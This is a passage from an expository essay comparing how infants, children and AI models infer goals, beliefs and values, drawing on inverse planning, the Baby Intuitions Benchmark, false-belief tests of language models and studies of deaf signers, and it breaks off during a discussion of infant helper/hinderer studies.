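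De Font-Reaulx's main example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. A simple inverse reinforcement learning program might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, which would give no basis for predicting that she will avoid a colleague with a cough. De Font-Reaulx proposes a formula in which the value of an outcome is its value for its own sake plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about. Suppose having the flu is worth −100 to Miriam, staying well is worth 0, and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 15% to 5%. Her expected loss falls from 15 to 5, so the vaccine is worth 10 to her even if she gets nothing out of the injection itself. The same reasoning gives a value for avoiding the colleague, although she has never shown any attitude towards him.

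If he is right, we could infer a very large number of someone's values from a few basic ones and their beliefs about the world, including their attitudes to catastrophes that have never happened. This seriously challenges the view that human values are an irreducibly long list. But his formula mainly helps the machine extend values it already has right, because it works just as well if we reverse every value. A Miriam who wanted the flu would value the vaccine at −10, and if she also planned backwards she would still get the injection. The single normative assumption that Miriam isn't planning backwards would fix the direction of all her connected values.

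Understanding how a person's wants and beliefs fit together doesn't settle what to do when a want depends on a false belief, as de Font-Reaulx acknowledges. He describes a person who values smoking only because he believes that it hardly affects his health. Even if a machine understood this perfectly, its designers would still have to decide whether it should help him get cigarettes.

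## How infants and machines attribute goals

Before they can talk, infants already make some of the assumptions that people use to work out what others want. In their first year, they seem to expect that a person who keeps reaching for a toy wants it, and that someone who wants a toy will take a short route to it. Infants can't say what they expect, so psychologists measure how long they look at things.

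### What looking times show

Infants tend to look longer at events that surprise them. In a *violation-of-expectation* experiment, researchers first show an infant several similar events so that the infant can form an expectation, a stage called familiarization. Then they show one event that fits the expectation and another that breaks it. If infants on average look longer at the one that breaks it, the researchers conclude that the infants had the expectation.

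Infants stare at new things as well as surprising ones, so a good experiment makes the surprising event look more like the earlier events than the unsurprising one does. Amanda Woodward did this in a 1998 experiment described in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021). Infants of 5 and 9 months watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left instead of a bear on the right. Then the toys changed places. Infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached right for the ball, even though they had already seen it reach left. They apparently expected the hand to reach for the same object rather than the same place.

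Li, Yasuda and colleagues (2024) report in *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* that 5-month-olds in the same research did not have this expectation about a mechanical claw. A claw that keeps touching the ball also draws attention to it, so if attention alone explained the result, infants should have reacted to the claw in the same way.

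In 1995, György Gergely and colleagues tested whether 12-month-old infants expect agents to act efficiently. The infants watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a large circle. The researchers then removed the obstacle and showed the small circle either going straight to the large one or jumping as before. Infants looked longer at the unnecessary jump, although they had already seen that movement many times. Other infants, who had first watched the circle jump without an obstacle in its way, showed no expectation about what it would do next.

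When infants, as a group, look longer at one of two events, they have told the events apart and found that one more worth watching. Their looking doesn't show whether they represent the hand as wanting the ball or have just learned that this hand goes with this ball. Equal looking is harder to interpret, because infants may have had no expectation, failed to follow the display, or been drawn to something the researchers hadn't considered.

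### Working backwards from a path

Many researchers explain these expectations with *inverse planning*, a model in which an observer sees an agent's path and works backward to its goal. The observer assumes that the agent tends to choose whatever gives the most reward minus effort, and then uses Bayes' rule to compare the possible goals.

Suppose Anna is in a library and wants to go either to the printer or to the window. The printer is two steps in front of her, but a long table is in the way. She can reach the printer in 6 steps by going around the left end of the table, or in 8 by going around the right end. The window is 4 steps to her right. If she walked to the left end of the table and then turned back, reaching the window would take 8 steps. Each step subtracts 1 from her score, and reaching her goal adds 10.

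| | If she wants the printer | If she wants the window |
|---|---|---|
| Reward minus cost of turning left | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| Reward minus cost of turning right | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Chance that she turns left | 88% | 2% |

The last row assumes that Anna is noisily rational with β = 1, so the chance of each turn is proportional to e^(reward − cost). For the printer, that gives e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + e²), or about 0.88. Now Anna turns left. If the observer began by thinking the two goals equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

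chance that she wants the printer = 0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 0.02) ≈ 98%

The observer is almost certain after one turn, while Anna is still heading away from both goals. As with Maya's cake, the answer depends on how Anna plans. If she planned backwards (β = −1), the chance that she wants the printer would fall to about 11% after the same left turn.

The model also explains the pointless jump. If someone removed the table, the printer would be 2 steps away, and the chance of Anna taking the old 6-step route would fall from 88% to about 2%. If she took it anyway, an observer who assumed that she avoids needless steps would be surprised, but one who had learned only the shape of her path would not.

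An observer can also infer from a detour how much an agent wants something. Reaching the printer takes Anna two more steps than reaching the window, so if she always chose the best option, the printer would have to be worth at least two steps more to her. Shari Liu and colleagues reported in 2017 that 10-month-olds make this kind of inference, attributing more value to an object when an agent goes to more trouble to reach it.

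Adults' judgements fit the model well in Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*. Participants ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. Someone who takes candy X alone instead of candies A, B, C and D together probably likes X a lot. Someone who takes X and three other candies instead of a single candy may just want more candy. In another experiment, participants did not expect choosers to pick the best option every time. The brain could reach the same answers without performing the model's calculation, so the match is stronger evidence of what people infer than of how they infer it.

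Real agents also make plans that fail. The program in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) assumes that an agent plans a little way ahead, acts, and then plans again. In one example, an agent uses up a key to get closer to a blue gem, without realising that it needs to collect two more keys first. The agent never gets the gem, but the program correctly infers that the gem was its goal. The researchers had built this kind of short-sightedness into the model, much as Evans and colleagues did with temptation.

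### Infants and networks on the same videos

Gandhi and colleagues built the Baby Intuitions Benchmark to give infants and machines the same test. Its videos show simple shapes, without eyes or limbs, moving around a grid seen from above. In each episode, an agent behaves consistently in eight familiarization trials, and a ninth trial shows either an expected or an unexpected outcome. In one task, the agent keeps going to the same one of two objects, and then the objects swap places, as Woodward's toys did.

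In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (2023), Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues tested 11-month-olds on these videos over Zoom while the parents kept their eyes closed. At the end of each trial, the picture froze until the infant looked away for two seconds, up to a maximum of one minute. The first experiment had 26 infants and two tasks. The second had 58 infants and six tasks, with 47 to 49 infants contributing to each task.

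In both experiments, infants looked longer at the unexpected outcome in the two tasks closest to the classic studies. They expected the agent to follow its chosen object to a new place, and to stop going around obstacles once they were gone. The evidence for the object result is not strong by itself, since infants with no expectation would produce a difference that large about 5% of the time. Woodward's study and the infants' similar response in the first experiment make the result more believable.

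In the other four tasks, infants showed no clear difference:

- *A new agent.* A different shape might not share the first one's preferences. Infants looked slightly longer at the outcome that was supposed to be expected, perhaps because the new shape appeared only there.
- *A blocked goal.* An agent has a good reason to settle for another object when it can't reach its favourite. The walls also changed, so infants may have thought they were looking at a different place.
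- *An unneeded key.* An agent that has been using a key to remove a barrier shouldn't fetch it when nothing is in the way. Infants in earlier studies understood tools that they knew or had handled, but this key was unfamiliar.
- *An inefficient agent.* An agent that has always taken needless detours might or might not continue to do so.

Infants' response to the inefficient agent did not differ significantly from their response to efficient agents, which Stojnić and colleagues interpret as a sign that infants expect efficiency by default. But the response also did not differ significantly from what infants would show if they had no expectation, so this conclusion is weaker than the other two.

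The researchers also tested three neural networks, none of which had a built-in notion of a goal. Two predicted the agent's next movement, and the third predicted the next frame of the video. The researchers trained them on four-fifths of the benchmark's 28,000 training episodes, which at nine trials per episode is about 200,000 short videos. An infant saw eight videos before each test, but also had eleven months of life experience.

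The training episodes showed the parts of each task separately. In some, an agent travelled to a single object, and in others, it chose between two objects right beside it. It never had to travel to one of two objects, so a network could pass the test only by combining what it had learned. The researchers measured a network's surprise as its largest prediction error during a video.

All three networks predicted efficient movement almost perfectly, but none learned that the agent preferred a particular object. One predicted that the agent would return to the same place, the mistake that Woodward's infants had avoided. The other two usually predicted that it would go to whichever object was closer, regardless of its past choices. Stojnić and colleagues also compared each network's overall pattern of surprise with the infants' and found that a dummy model whose surprise was always zero came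 closer than any of them. This comparison is weaker evidence against the networks than it seems, because the infants' own looking times hardly differed on most of the tasks.

### Building in agents, or only attention

Researchers later tested two models with very different starting assumptions on the same benchmark. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) describes an inverse planning program. The program assumes that each agent has preferences among objects and some degree of efficiency, and it infers both from the familiarization trials.

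Suppose such a program starts out treating a red and a blue object as equally likely goals, counting one imaginary earlier choice for each. After the agent chooses blue eight times, the program puts the chance of blue next time at (1 + 8) ÷ (2 + 8), or 90%, so a move to red would be surprising. Eight trials are enough because the program is already set up to look for a goal between the two objects.

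Hein and Diepold (2023), in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, trained a video transformer, a network that learns which parts of its input are relevant to which others, on the benchmark's training episodes. They did not build in any concept of an agent or a goal. To save memory, they limited the network's input to the three patches of each frame that had changed most since the previous frame. Usually only the agent moves in these videos, so this also focused the network on the agent.

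The table shows how often each model was less surprised by the outcome that the benchmark's designers considered expected. Guessing would score 50%.

| Task | 11-month-olds | Three early networks | Bayesian program | Video transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same object, new place | Looked longer at the unexpected outcome | 26–48% | 99.7% | 82.1% |
| New agent | No clear difference | 48–50% | 99.2% | 49.1% |
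| Blocked goal | No clear difference | 74–82% | 99.7% | 89.8% |
| Efficient agent | Looked longer at the unexpected outcome | 95–99.5% | 95.8% | 98.3% |
| Inefficient agent | No clear difference | 50–74% | 96.6% | 29.5% |
| Unneeded key | No clear difference | 67–80% | 98.5% | 92.6% |

The Bayesian program's near-perfect scores show how much the right assumptions can help, but its programmers supplied more than a general idea of agents. They gave it the positions of the shapes, so it didn't have to find them in the video. They also built in the assumption that goals are objects, so it couldn't make the mistake the first task is designed to catch, which is inferring that an agent prefers a place.

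It also did far better than the infants on the tasks where they showed no clear difference. High scores therefore measure agreement with the designers, and infants don't always agree with them. The transformer's 29.5% also reflects disagreement with the designers, who thought an observer should be less surprised by a detour from an agent that had always taken detours. The transformer was slightly more surprised by it, which Hein and Diepold consider closer to how infants responded.

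The transformer succeeded on the first task with the same training episodes as the early networks and fewer adjustable connections than the two whose sizes are known. It learned to expect agents to go for objects instead of places, mostly by predicting what would happen next. The early networks therefore failed partly because of their design, and their failure doesn't show that a network must start with a concept of goals.

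The transformer scored 92.6% on a task about keys, but its mistakes show that it had learned something narrower than an infant's common sense and did not understand what keys do. In the training episodes, the key was always next to the agent, so the agent picked it up first. In the tests the key was usually far away, but in 47% of cases the transformer still gave the key's position as a possibility for the agent's first step. It also often predicted that the barrier would vanish near the end of the video even if nobody had used the key, because barriers had disappeared then in training.

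Li and colleagues found similar limits in another transformer, trained to predict video frames. It did better on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark than earlier networks that had learned from data, but worse on new tasks with several interacting agents. One of these tasks was to predict whether an agent would approach a shape that had just moved a barrier out of the agent's way.

### What multimodal models do with moving triangles

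These experiments used small networks trained only on shapes on a grid. Today's multimodal models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text and images, infer simple goals much better.

*Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested 230 models on 1,503 questions about 12 abilities that develop in childhood. The models often matched or beat people on the more advanced abilities, but did worse on basic ones, such as knowing that an object still exists when it is out of sight. Following Jean Piaget's stages of development, the researchers counted working out what others want among the more advanced abilities. This looks odd given that Woodward's 5-month-olds noticed which toy a hand reached for, and it probably makes sense only if the questions require more than that. The researchers also altered images to change the right answer, and concluded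 that larger models relied more on shortcuts instead of understanding the concepts.

*How Well Can Vision-Language Models Understand Humans' Intention?* (Wen, Mainali and Sen, 2025) tested how well four models could identify the intentions of people in 30 images. GPT-4 did best, but the models often struggled with complicated scenes such as bullying or cheating. Smaller models sometimes named the right intention while relying on the wrong visual cues.

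*Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test to the infant experiments. It tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on twelve short animations of two triangles. In four of these, one triangle persuades, mocks or deceives the other. In another four, one chases or follows the other, and in the last four both drift at random. The models described each animation in their own words, and three language models scored the descriptions for how much intention they attributed to the triangles and how well they fitted the animation.

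The models' descriptions of the chasing clips scored close to those of typical adults in earlier studies. On the clips with persuasion and mockery, the models averaged 2.3 out of 5 for attributing intention, and every model scored below the adult average of 4.3. The models usually identified that one triangle was chasing the other but often missed that one was teasing the other.

Some of this gap may come from how the models saw the clips. Adults watched the animations, but each model received a single image with sixteen frames in a grid. When the frames had no numbers, none of the nine models ranked the clips from most to least intentional as mocking, chasing and random. With numbered frames, five did. Those five had apparently struggled to follow the order of events, not only to understand mockery.

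The researchers also showed four of the models the clips in reverse, and the average scores barely changed. This is worrying because reversing a clip can reverse its meaning. In a reversed film of a cat chasing a mouse, the mouse follows the cat. A model whose scores stay the same may be detecting only that two shapes move together, not which one is pursuing the other. The comparison with adults is also rough, because people scored the adults' descriptions while language models scored the machines'.

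None of these three tests uses the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, so they don't show how a current model would do on its six tasks. They do make it hard to argue that machines can't recognise simple goals. The remaining difficulties are mostly with recognising subtler intentions and following what is happening in the images, much as Guo and colleagues found when they tested models on everyday scenes.

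### Innate expectations or months of experience

Psychologists disagree about where infants' expectations come from, and Stojnić and colleagues describe three accounts. Elizabeth Spelke thinks infants have a connected set of abstract concepts about agents, including goals and efficiency, which many researchers regard as part of our evolutionary inheritance. Renée Baillargeon and colleagues go further, proposing that infants understand agents as having mental states. Woodward thinks the expectations develop separately, from infants' own experience of acting.

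The strongest evidence that these expectations are inherited is that they appear early and apply widely. Liu and Spelke reported in 2017 that 6-month-olds expect agents to act efficiently. Infants also attribute preferences to a box that seems to move by itself, and the 11-month-olds applied their expectations to plain shapes seen from above, which look like almost nothing in a nursery. But infants of that age might have generalised from months of watching people walk round furniture. Even a 5-month-old has seen many hands pick things up, and probably very few mechanical claws.

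The tool experiments support Woodward's account more directly. Infants who had handled an unfamiliar tool could understand someone else's use of it, while the 11-month-olds who had only watched someone use the key showed no sign of understanding it. This is good evidence that experience helps infants understand tool use, but it doesn't show that they need experience to see agents as having goals at all.

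The order of learning may also matter. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) points out that infants acquire a few core concepts early and build on them, while most AI models learn everything at once from the final task. An infant who first learned to pick out things that move by themselves would then find it much easier to learn what those things want. Hein and Diepold gave their network a crude version of this head start by showing it only the patches that had changed.

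On any of these accounts, people acquire the expectations too early to remember doing so. Adults who find it obvious why Anna turned left can't recall whether they had to learn that people avoid needless steps.

Stojnić and colleagues suggest that machines may need to start from the same core abilities as infants, whether engineers build these abilities in or machines learn them. The transformer's results make it less likely that engineers have to build them in, at least for simple goals. These results are much weaker evidence about infants, because two learners can reach the same expectation from different starting points. Spelke could be right that infants inherit their concept of a goal, even if a machine can learn to predict goal-directed behaviour without one.

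## How children and machines attribute beliefs

If Anna walks towards the printer, an observer can guess what she wants from where she goes. But if someone moved the printer this morning and Anna doesn't know, she will walk to where it used to be. An observer who considers only her goal and the layout of the room will predict the wrong route, so the observer also has to keep track of what Anna believes. Psychologists are especially interested in false beliefs, because a child can predict what someone with a true belief will do just by knowing where things are.

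### The false-belief task

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the standard test in 1983. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, describe it roughly like this:

1. Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play.
2. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to a drawer.
3. Maxi comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where he will look for it.
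4. The experimenter also asks where the chocolate really is and where Maxi put it, to check that the child has followed the story.

Four- and five-year-olds often answer that Maxi will look in the cupboard. Three-year-olds typically choose the drawer. They are right less often than the roughly half expected from guessing, so they aren't choosing at random. In another version, the child opens a crayon box, finds sweets inside, and has to say what Mary, who hasn't looked, will think is in it. Researchers can also ask what the child herself thought before she opened the box. Many three-year-olds say they thought it held sweets, misreporting a belief they held a minute earlier.

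Wellman and colleagues pooled 178 studies of false-belief tasks. Some versions of the task were easier than others, but children still went from below chance to above chance during the preschool years. If three-year-olds understood false beliefs and were only confused by the task, as some researchers suspected, the difference between ages should have disappeared in simpler versions, but it didn't. Age, country and four features of the task together accounted for 55% of the variation in scores.

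### Earlier success without words

In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds might already understand false beliefs. The infants watched a woman hide a toy in one of two boxes. The toy then moved to the other box, sometimes without her seeing. When she hadn't seen it move, infants looked longer if she reached for the box that now held the toy, as though they expected her to look where she had left it. According to *False belief understanding in deaf children*, other researchers have reported success on nonverbal tests with children aged 6 to 24 months.

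Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) review the evidence that infants expect people to act in line with what they know, don't know or falsely believe. If that is right, it is unclear why three-year-olds fail the Maxi false-belief task. One suggestion is that answering a question takes extra skills, such as holding back what you know to be true. Meristo and Surian (2025), in *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, discuss this suggestion but also warn that many of the best-known infant results have not replicated consistently.

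Doerrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) gave 66 two-year-olds four kinds of non-verbal test. Neither the test of anticipatory looking (where a child looks before a character acts) nor a test that involved communicating with an adult reproduced the earlier findings. *Do infants understand false beliefs?*, a sceptical paper, called the question open and urged laboratories to run a large test together.

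A collaboration of this kind, ManyBabies 2, first tested something easier than false belief. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, report its results for 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. The adults' anticipatory looks differed depending on whether a character knew something or not, but the toddlers' looks did not. In pilot studies, toddlers had correctly anticipated simple goal-directed actions. Baillargeon was one of the many researchers involved.

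The researchers acknowledge that the result may reflect a limit of the method with small children rather than of what the children understand. Either way, anticipatory looking is now poor evidence that toddlers grasp false beliefs, since it didn't show them distinguishing knowledge from ignorance. We can't judge from this result whether Onishi and Baillargeon's experiment was sound, because they measured surprise after the action.

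Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) take a position in between. They think toddlers first understand beliefs practically, while dealing directly with someone who is misinformed, and only at preschool age learn to make judgements about an absent or imaginary person's mistake. The improvement at preschool age is much better established than any finding about infants, so it is a firmer basis for studying what the ability depends on.

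### Deaf children and conversation

About 90% to 95% of deaf children have hearing parents who don't know a sign language, and few of those parents become fluent (Gagne and Coppola, 2017, *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*). These children grow up watching people but with little conversation they can follow. Deaf children of signing parents have such conversation around them from birth. Comparing the two groups helps separate the effect of early conversation from that of deafness.

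Peterson and Siegal made the comparison after a surprise. Meristo and Surian describe how they first tested 26 deaf children with an average age of ten and a half, and only 35% passed both versions of the task. But the two children who had signing parents did well. In a follow-up, the researchers gave three false-belief tasks to larger groups:

| Group | Children | Average age | Tasks passed, out of 3 |
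|---|---|---|---|
| Deaf, hearing family, learned to sign late | 34 | 9 years 4 months | 1.44 |
| Deaf, fluent signer at home | 11 | 10 years 3 months | 2.73 |
| Moderate to severe hearing loss, spoken language | 14 | 9 years 2 months | 2.21 |
| Autistic | 22 | 9 years 6 months | 1.59 |
| Hearing preschoolers | 21 | 4 years 6 months | 2.52 |

The late signers did worse than hearing children half their age. Teachers rated the language skills of the three groups with hearing loss about equally, so poor language at the time of the test probably doesn't explain the result. Peterson and Siegal suggest that fluent signing at home lets a family talk about things they can't point to, such as what someone thinks.

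In *Language and theory of mind*, Schick, Villiers and Hoffmeister (2007) found the same pattern in 176 deaf children aged about four to eight. Those with deaf parents performed identically to 42 hearing children of the same age, but deaf children with hearing parents were significantly behind, whether they used American Sign Language or spoken English. Vocabulary and the ability to understand sentences that contain another sentence, such as "Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the cupboard", both predicted success.

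Late signers might understand Maxi's mistake but be unable to follow the story. To test this, Woolfe, Want and Siegal, in *Signposts to Development*, used pictures of thoughts in two studies with 100 and 39 participants, and late signers were still behind. In Schick and colleagues' study, language skills also predicted success on tasks that needed very few words. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* takes this as a sign that children need language to develop the reasoning itself, as well as to understand the question.

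Meristo and colleagues removed words from the task altogether. They showed toddlers a cartoon in which a mouse changes its hiding place while the cat chasing it is away. All ten hearing toddlers looked first at the exit where the cat would wrongly expect the mouse, but none of the ten deaf toddlers with hearing parents did. This would be very strong evidence if it held up, but the study tested only 20 children and measured anticipatory looking, the method that failed to separate knowledge from ignorance in 521 children.

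Early conversation at home may not be enough. In another study that Meristo and Surian review, children in Estonia and Sweden took eight tests of understanding minds, including some for older children. Native signers whose schools taught in both sign and speech averaged 82%, the same as hearing children. Native signers at schools that taught through speech and lipreading averaged 56%. The children weren't assigned to schools at random, so other differences may have contributed.

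### Nicaraguan signers

Nicaraguan Sign Language began in the 1970s, when a new school brought together deaf children who had no shared language. They developed a simple system of signs, and younger children who arrived later made it much richer. As adults, the first children had spent decades among other people but had few signs for thinking or knowing.

Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, tested these adults and some of the younger signers with stories told in pictures. In one story, described in Scientific American, two boys store a toy under a bed, one boy leaves, and the other moves the toy. Participants had to choose the picture that completed the story. Tager-Flusberg (2011) explains in *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind* that the only people who passed used signs such as "think" and "know", and that all of them came from the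 younger group. Two years later, many of the older signers had learned such signs, and they passed too.

Tager-Flusberg calls this a conclusive demonstration that language plays a causal role. The result does show that a lifetime of watching people wasn't enough for these adults to pass. The improvement is harder to attribute to the new signs alone, because the older signers learned them by spending time with younger ones, and those conversations could have taught them about other people's thoughts in several ways.

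Gagne and Coppola later tested four deaf Nicaraguan adults, aged 26 to 35, who had never learned a conventional language and communicated through their own gestures. The researchers avoided stories, since people who have never been to school may not know how to read a row of pictures. Each participant chose the best of three plates of cookies, the one with four, and discovered that those cookies were ceramic. Then a newcomer arrived, and the participant could earn money by predicting which plate the newcomer would choose. All four participants predicted the plate with two real cookies, even though the newcomer didn't know that the other plate's four cookies were ceramic. They made the same kind of mistake with a matchbox that held a key.

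These adults had no trouble saying what another person could see, and their answers showed that they remembered the trick. But four people is a very small group. If each had a 50% chance of passing the cookie test, all four would fail about 6% of the time. Only three of the six early signers whom Gagne and Coppola tested passed it, and only four of eight hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling did. Those hearing adults had spoken a full language since childhood and surely knew that people can be fooled, so the test must miss some people who understand this.

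The four adults seem to have had difficulty with beliefs in particular. They did as well as the early signers and the hearing adults on a false-photograph task, which requires remembering how a scene looked before it changed. Similarly, Gagne, Goico and colleagues (2018) write in *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not* that adults with at least 25 years of life experience but little or no exposure to language can work out what other people see, yet show limited understanding of false beliefs.

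### Different countries, and autism

Wellman and colleagues pooled studies from a range of countries. A child's country helped predict her score, so the ability doesn't develop at exactly the same age everywhere. But across countries, children went from scoring below chance to scoring above it. We might expect this if children inherit a mechanism that matures at about four, but also if adults everywhere talk to small children about what people think.

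Autism has seemed to offer better evidence for a built-in mechanism. Wellman and colleagues note that many autistic children who reason well about physical events fail false-belief tasks, while children with Down syndrome who have a similar mental age often pass. General intelligence doesn't explain that difference, so many psychologists concluded that autism impairs something specific to understanding minds.

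The table shows why a failed test doesn't reveal why the child failed. Late signers and autistic children scored about the same, and the late signers' difficulty seems to come from having missed out on conversation. Language also matters in autism. Tager-Flusberg reports that autistic children who have mastered sentences such as "Fred thought that Mary was sleeping" are more likely to pass. She doubts that passing always means the same thing, because autistic people who pass the spoken task often don't look in advance to where the mistaken character will go. She suggests that they may be working out the answer step by step. Anticipatory looking is an unreliable measure, but her suggestion is plausible, and a similar question arises about machines.

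### How much language alone can supply

During pretraining, a language model learns from text, without having conversations or playmates. If such a model can predict what a mistaken person will do, language must contain the information needed to make that prediction.

Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, tested this with GPT-3 and 12 new stories. In one of them, Sean puts a book in a box, and someone else moves it to a basket. Sean either watches this happen or is out of the room. The story ends "Sean thinks the book is in the", or "Sean goes to get the book from the", and the researchers compared the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to the two possible next words:

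log odds = ln(probability of "box") − ln(probability of "basket")

If the model gives "box" 30% and "basket" 10%, the log odds are ln 3, or about 1.1. A positive number means the model gives a higher probability to the place where Sean left the book, which is right only if he didn't see it move. Each story had 16 versions that varied details such as which place came first, to make it harder for a model to succeed by repeating the last place mentioned.

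GPT-3 chose the right word 74.5% of the time, and people 82.7%. The smallest related models did no better than chance. The researchers also used GPT-3's log odds to predict each person's answer. Adding whether Sean had seen the move improved the predictions considerably, so the model had not captured everything about how people use this fact. Trott and colleagues conclude that exposure to language can account for some, but not all, of people's sensitivity to belief.

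People's lead over GPT-3 depends on which participants are counted. Of the 1,156 participants, the researchers excluded 513 for failing at least one question about where the object was. Among all participants who named one of the two places, accuracy was 73.1%, slightly below the model's. Most of the wrong answers to the checking questions named neither place, which suggests that those people weren't paying attention, so the 82.7% accuracy after exclusions is probably the fairer figure.

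Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, repeated the test on 41 models that anyone can download. Fourteen were reliably sensitive to what the character had seen. The best model again scored 74.5%, and the average was 56.4%. No model's results fully accounted for how people answered. Scores were about 8 percentage points higher, on average, for each tenfold increase in model size.

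Both people and models were more likely to choose the old location after "Sean thinks" than after "Sean goes to get", even when Sean had seen the move. English speakers often say that someone "thinks" something when they doubt it, and a learner could pick this up from word patterns. The wording effect in people fell in the middle of the models' range. Whether Sean had seen the move affected people's answers more than any model's, perhaps because using that information requires keeping track of events as well as learning word patterns.

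In this study, the researchers measured what fairly small models can learn from language statistics. They left out the leading commercial models because companies disclose too little about their training, so we can infer little from the results about what the best current systems can do.

### High scores and altered stories

Larger models soon scored higher. Michal Kosinski tested GPT-4 on 40 new false-belief tasks written by an assistant who didn't know his hypothesis, and it solved about as many as six-year-olds do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues reported that GPT-4 matched or beat people at recognising false beliefs, hints and misdirection. It did worse at noticing when someone had unknowingly said something hurtful, apparently because it tended not to commit to an answer.

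Small changes to a story could undo this kind of success. In one classic version, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside, so she thinks it contains chocolate. When Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 often still answered that she would believe the label, although she could see the popcorn. The model had apparently learned how stories about mislabelled bags usually go, but had not reliably learned that people believe what they see.

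In 2024, Yuling Gu and colleagues built SimpleToM to test whether models use the beliefs they attribute to people. In one story, Mary picks up a can of mouldy crisps in a shop and walks to the till. Most models could say that Mary didn't know about the mould. They were worse at predicting that she would pay for the can, and worse still at judging whether paying was reasonable. A person who realises that Mary doesn't know would hardly notice the further step of predicting what she will do.

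The models in these experiments are now old. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, reports that leading models match people on many tests of this kind. But it describes their success as brittle when researchers change the format, and says that models that correctly state someone's belief don't always act accordingly. For example, a calendar program could correctly state that the colleague thinks her interview is tomorrow, then send her a message that makes sense only if she knows it is today.

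### Whether the process is the same

Trott and colleagues describe two opposite ways to interpret a machine's success, which they call the duck test and axiomatic rejection. The duck test view is that if behaviour is enough for us to credit infants and apes with understanding beliefs, it should be enough for machines. Axiomatic rejection is the view that a program with no body or social life can't understand beliefs, so if it passes, the test must be faulty. Ullman argues that a test can be valid for people but not for a language model, because the model may reach the same answers in a different way.

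Ullman's position fits the evidence best. Axiomatic rejection would make every experiment on machines pointless, while the duck test view relies heavily on a single kind of test. Even among people, tests that supposedly measure theory of mind often correlate poorly with each other, as Trott and colleagues point out, and some are poor predictors of social behavior.

*Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2024 study in which Zhu and colleagues trained probes on two fairly small models. Probes are simple programs that try to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. They could separately recover what a character believed and what was really true, so the models represented both. This counts against the idea that the models only match surface wording. But a probe can show that information is present without showing how the model uses it, and people might represent the same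 facts very differently.

Another way is to vary the evidence. The philosopher Marta Halina proposed this for animals, which might respond to something visible, such as a turned head, without any concept of not seeing. Closed eyes, a turned head and a solid barrier look different, but they all stop a person from seeing. A learner that treats them alike, including in combinations it hasn't met before, probably has a general concept of not seeing. Ullman's transparent bag is a test of this sort, and GPT-3.5 often failed it.

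Language seems to provide much of what a learner needs to attribute beliefs. Deaf children who miss early conversation acquire the ability years late, and neural networks that begin with no concept of a person acquire at least part of it from text. This makes it more plausible that a machine could learn this part of folk psychology without engineers building it in. But the machine may make different mistakes from a person, or make mistakes where a person wouldn't. For example, an assistant that has learned mainly from stories may track who knows what in an ordinary office very well, but go wrong when two colleagues share a screen that one of them can't read.

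## How children and machines learn commonsense morality

Maxi's mother may have moved his chocolate to tease him, or she may have been tidying up. Most people would blame her for teasing him but not for tidying. To judge her, they have to work out what she wanted and believed, but they also need a standard for how a parent should treat a child. Psychologists disagree about whether infants have the beginnings of such a standard.

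### Helpers and hinderers

*Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom, provides the best-known evidence that infants evaluate others before they can talk. Infants of 6 and 10 months watched a climber, a wooden shape with eyes, try and fail to get up a hill. In some scenes a helper pushed it up from below, and in others a hinderer pushed it back down. An experimenter then offered the infant the helper and the hinderer. All 12 of the younger infants and 14 of the 16 older ones reached for the helper. In further tests, infants preferred the helper to a neutral character, and the neutral character to the hinderer.

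*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* offers a simpler explanation. The climber bounced when the helper got it to the top, and infants may just have liked whichever character went with the bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied with experiments that compared the effects of the bouncing and the direction of the climber's gaze. Infants preferred the helper when the climber looked towards the top of the hill. That makes sense if infants care whether the climber gets what it wants, because a climber that isn't looking up the hill may not want to go there.

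Other laboratories then had trouble replicating the basic result. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, took detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure, and 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper. A sample of 32 can't rule out a modest preference. If 60% of all infants preferred helpers, half or fewer would still choose the helper in about one in six samples of that size.

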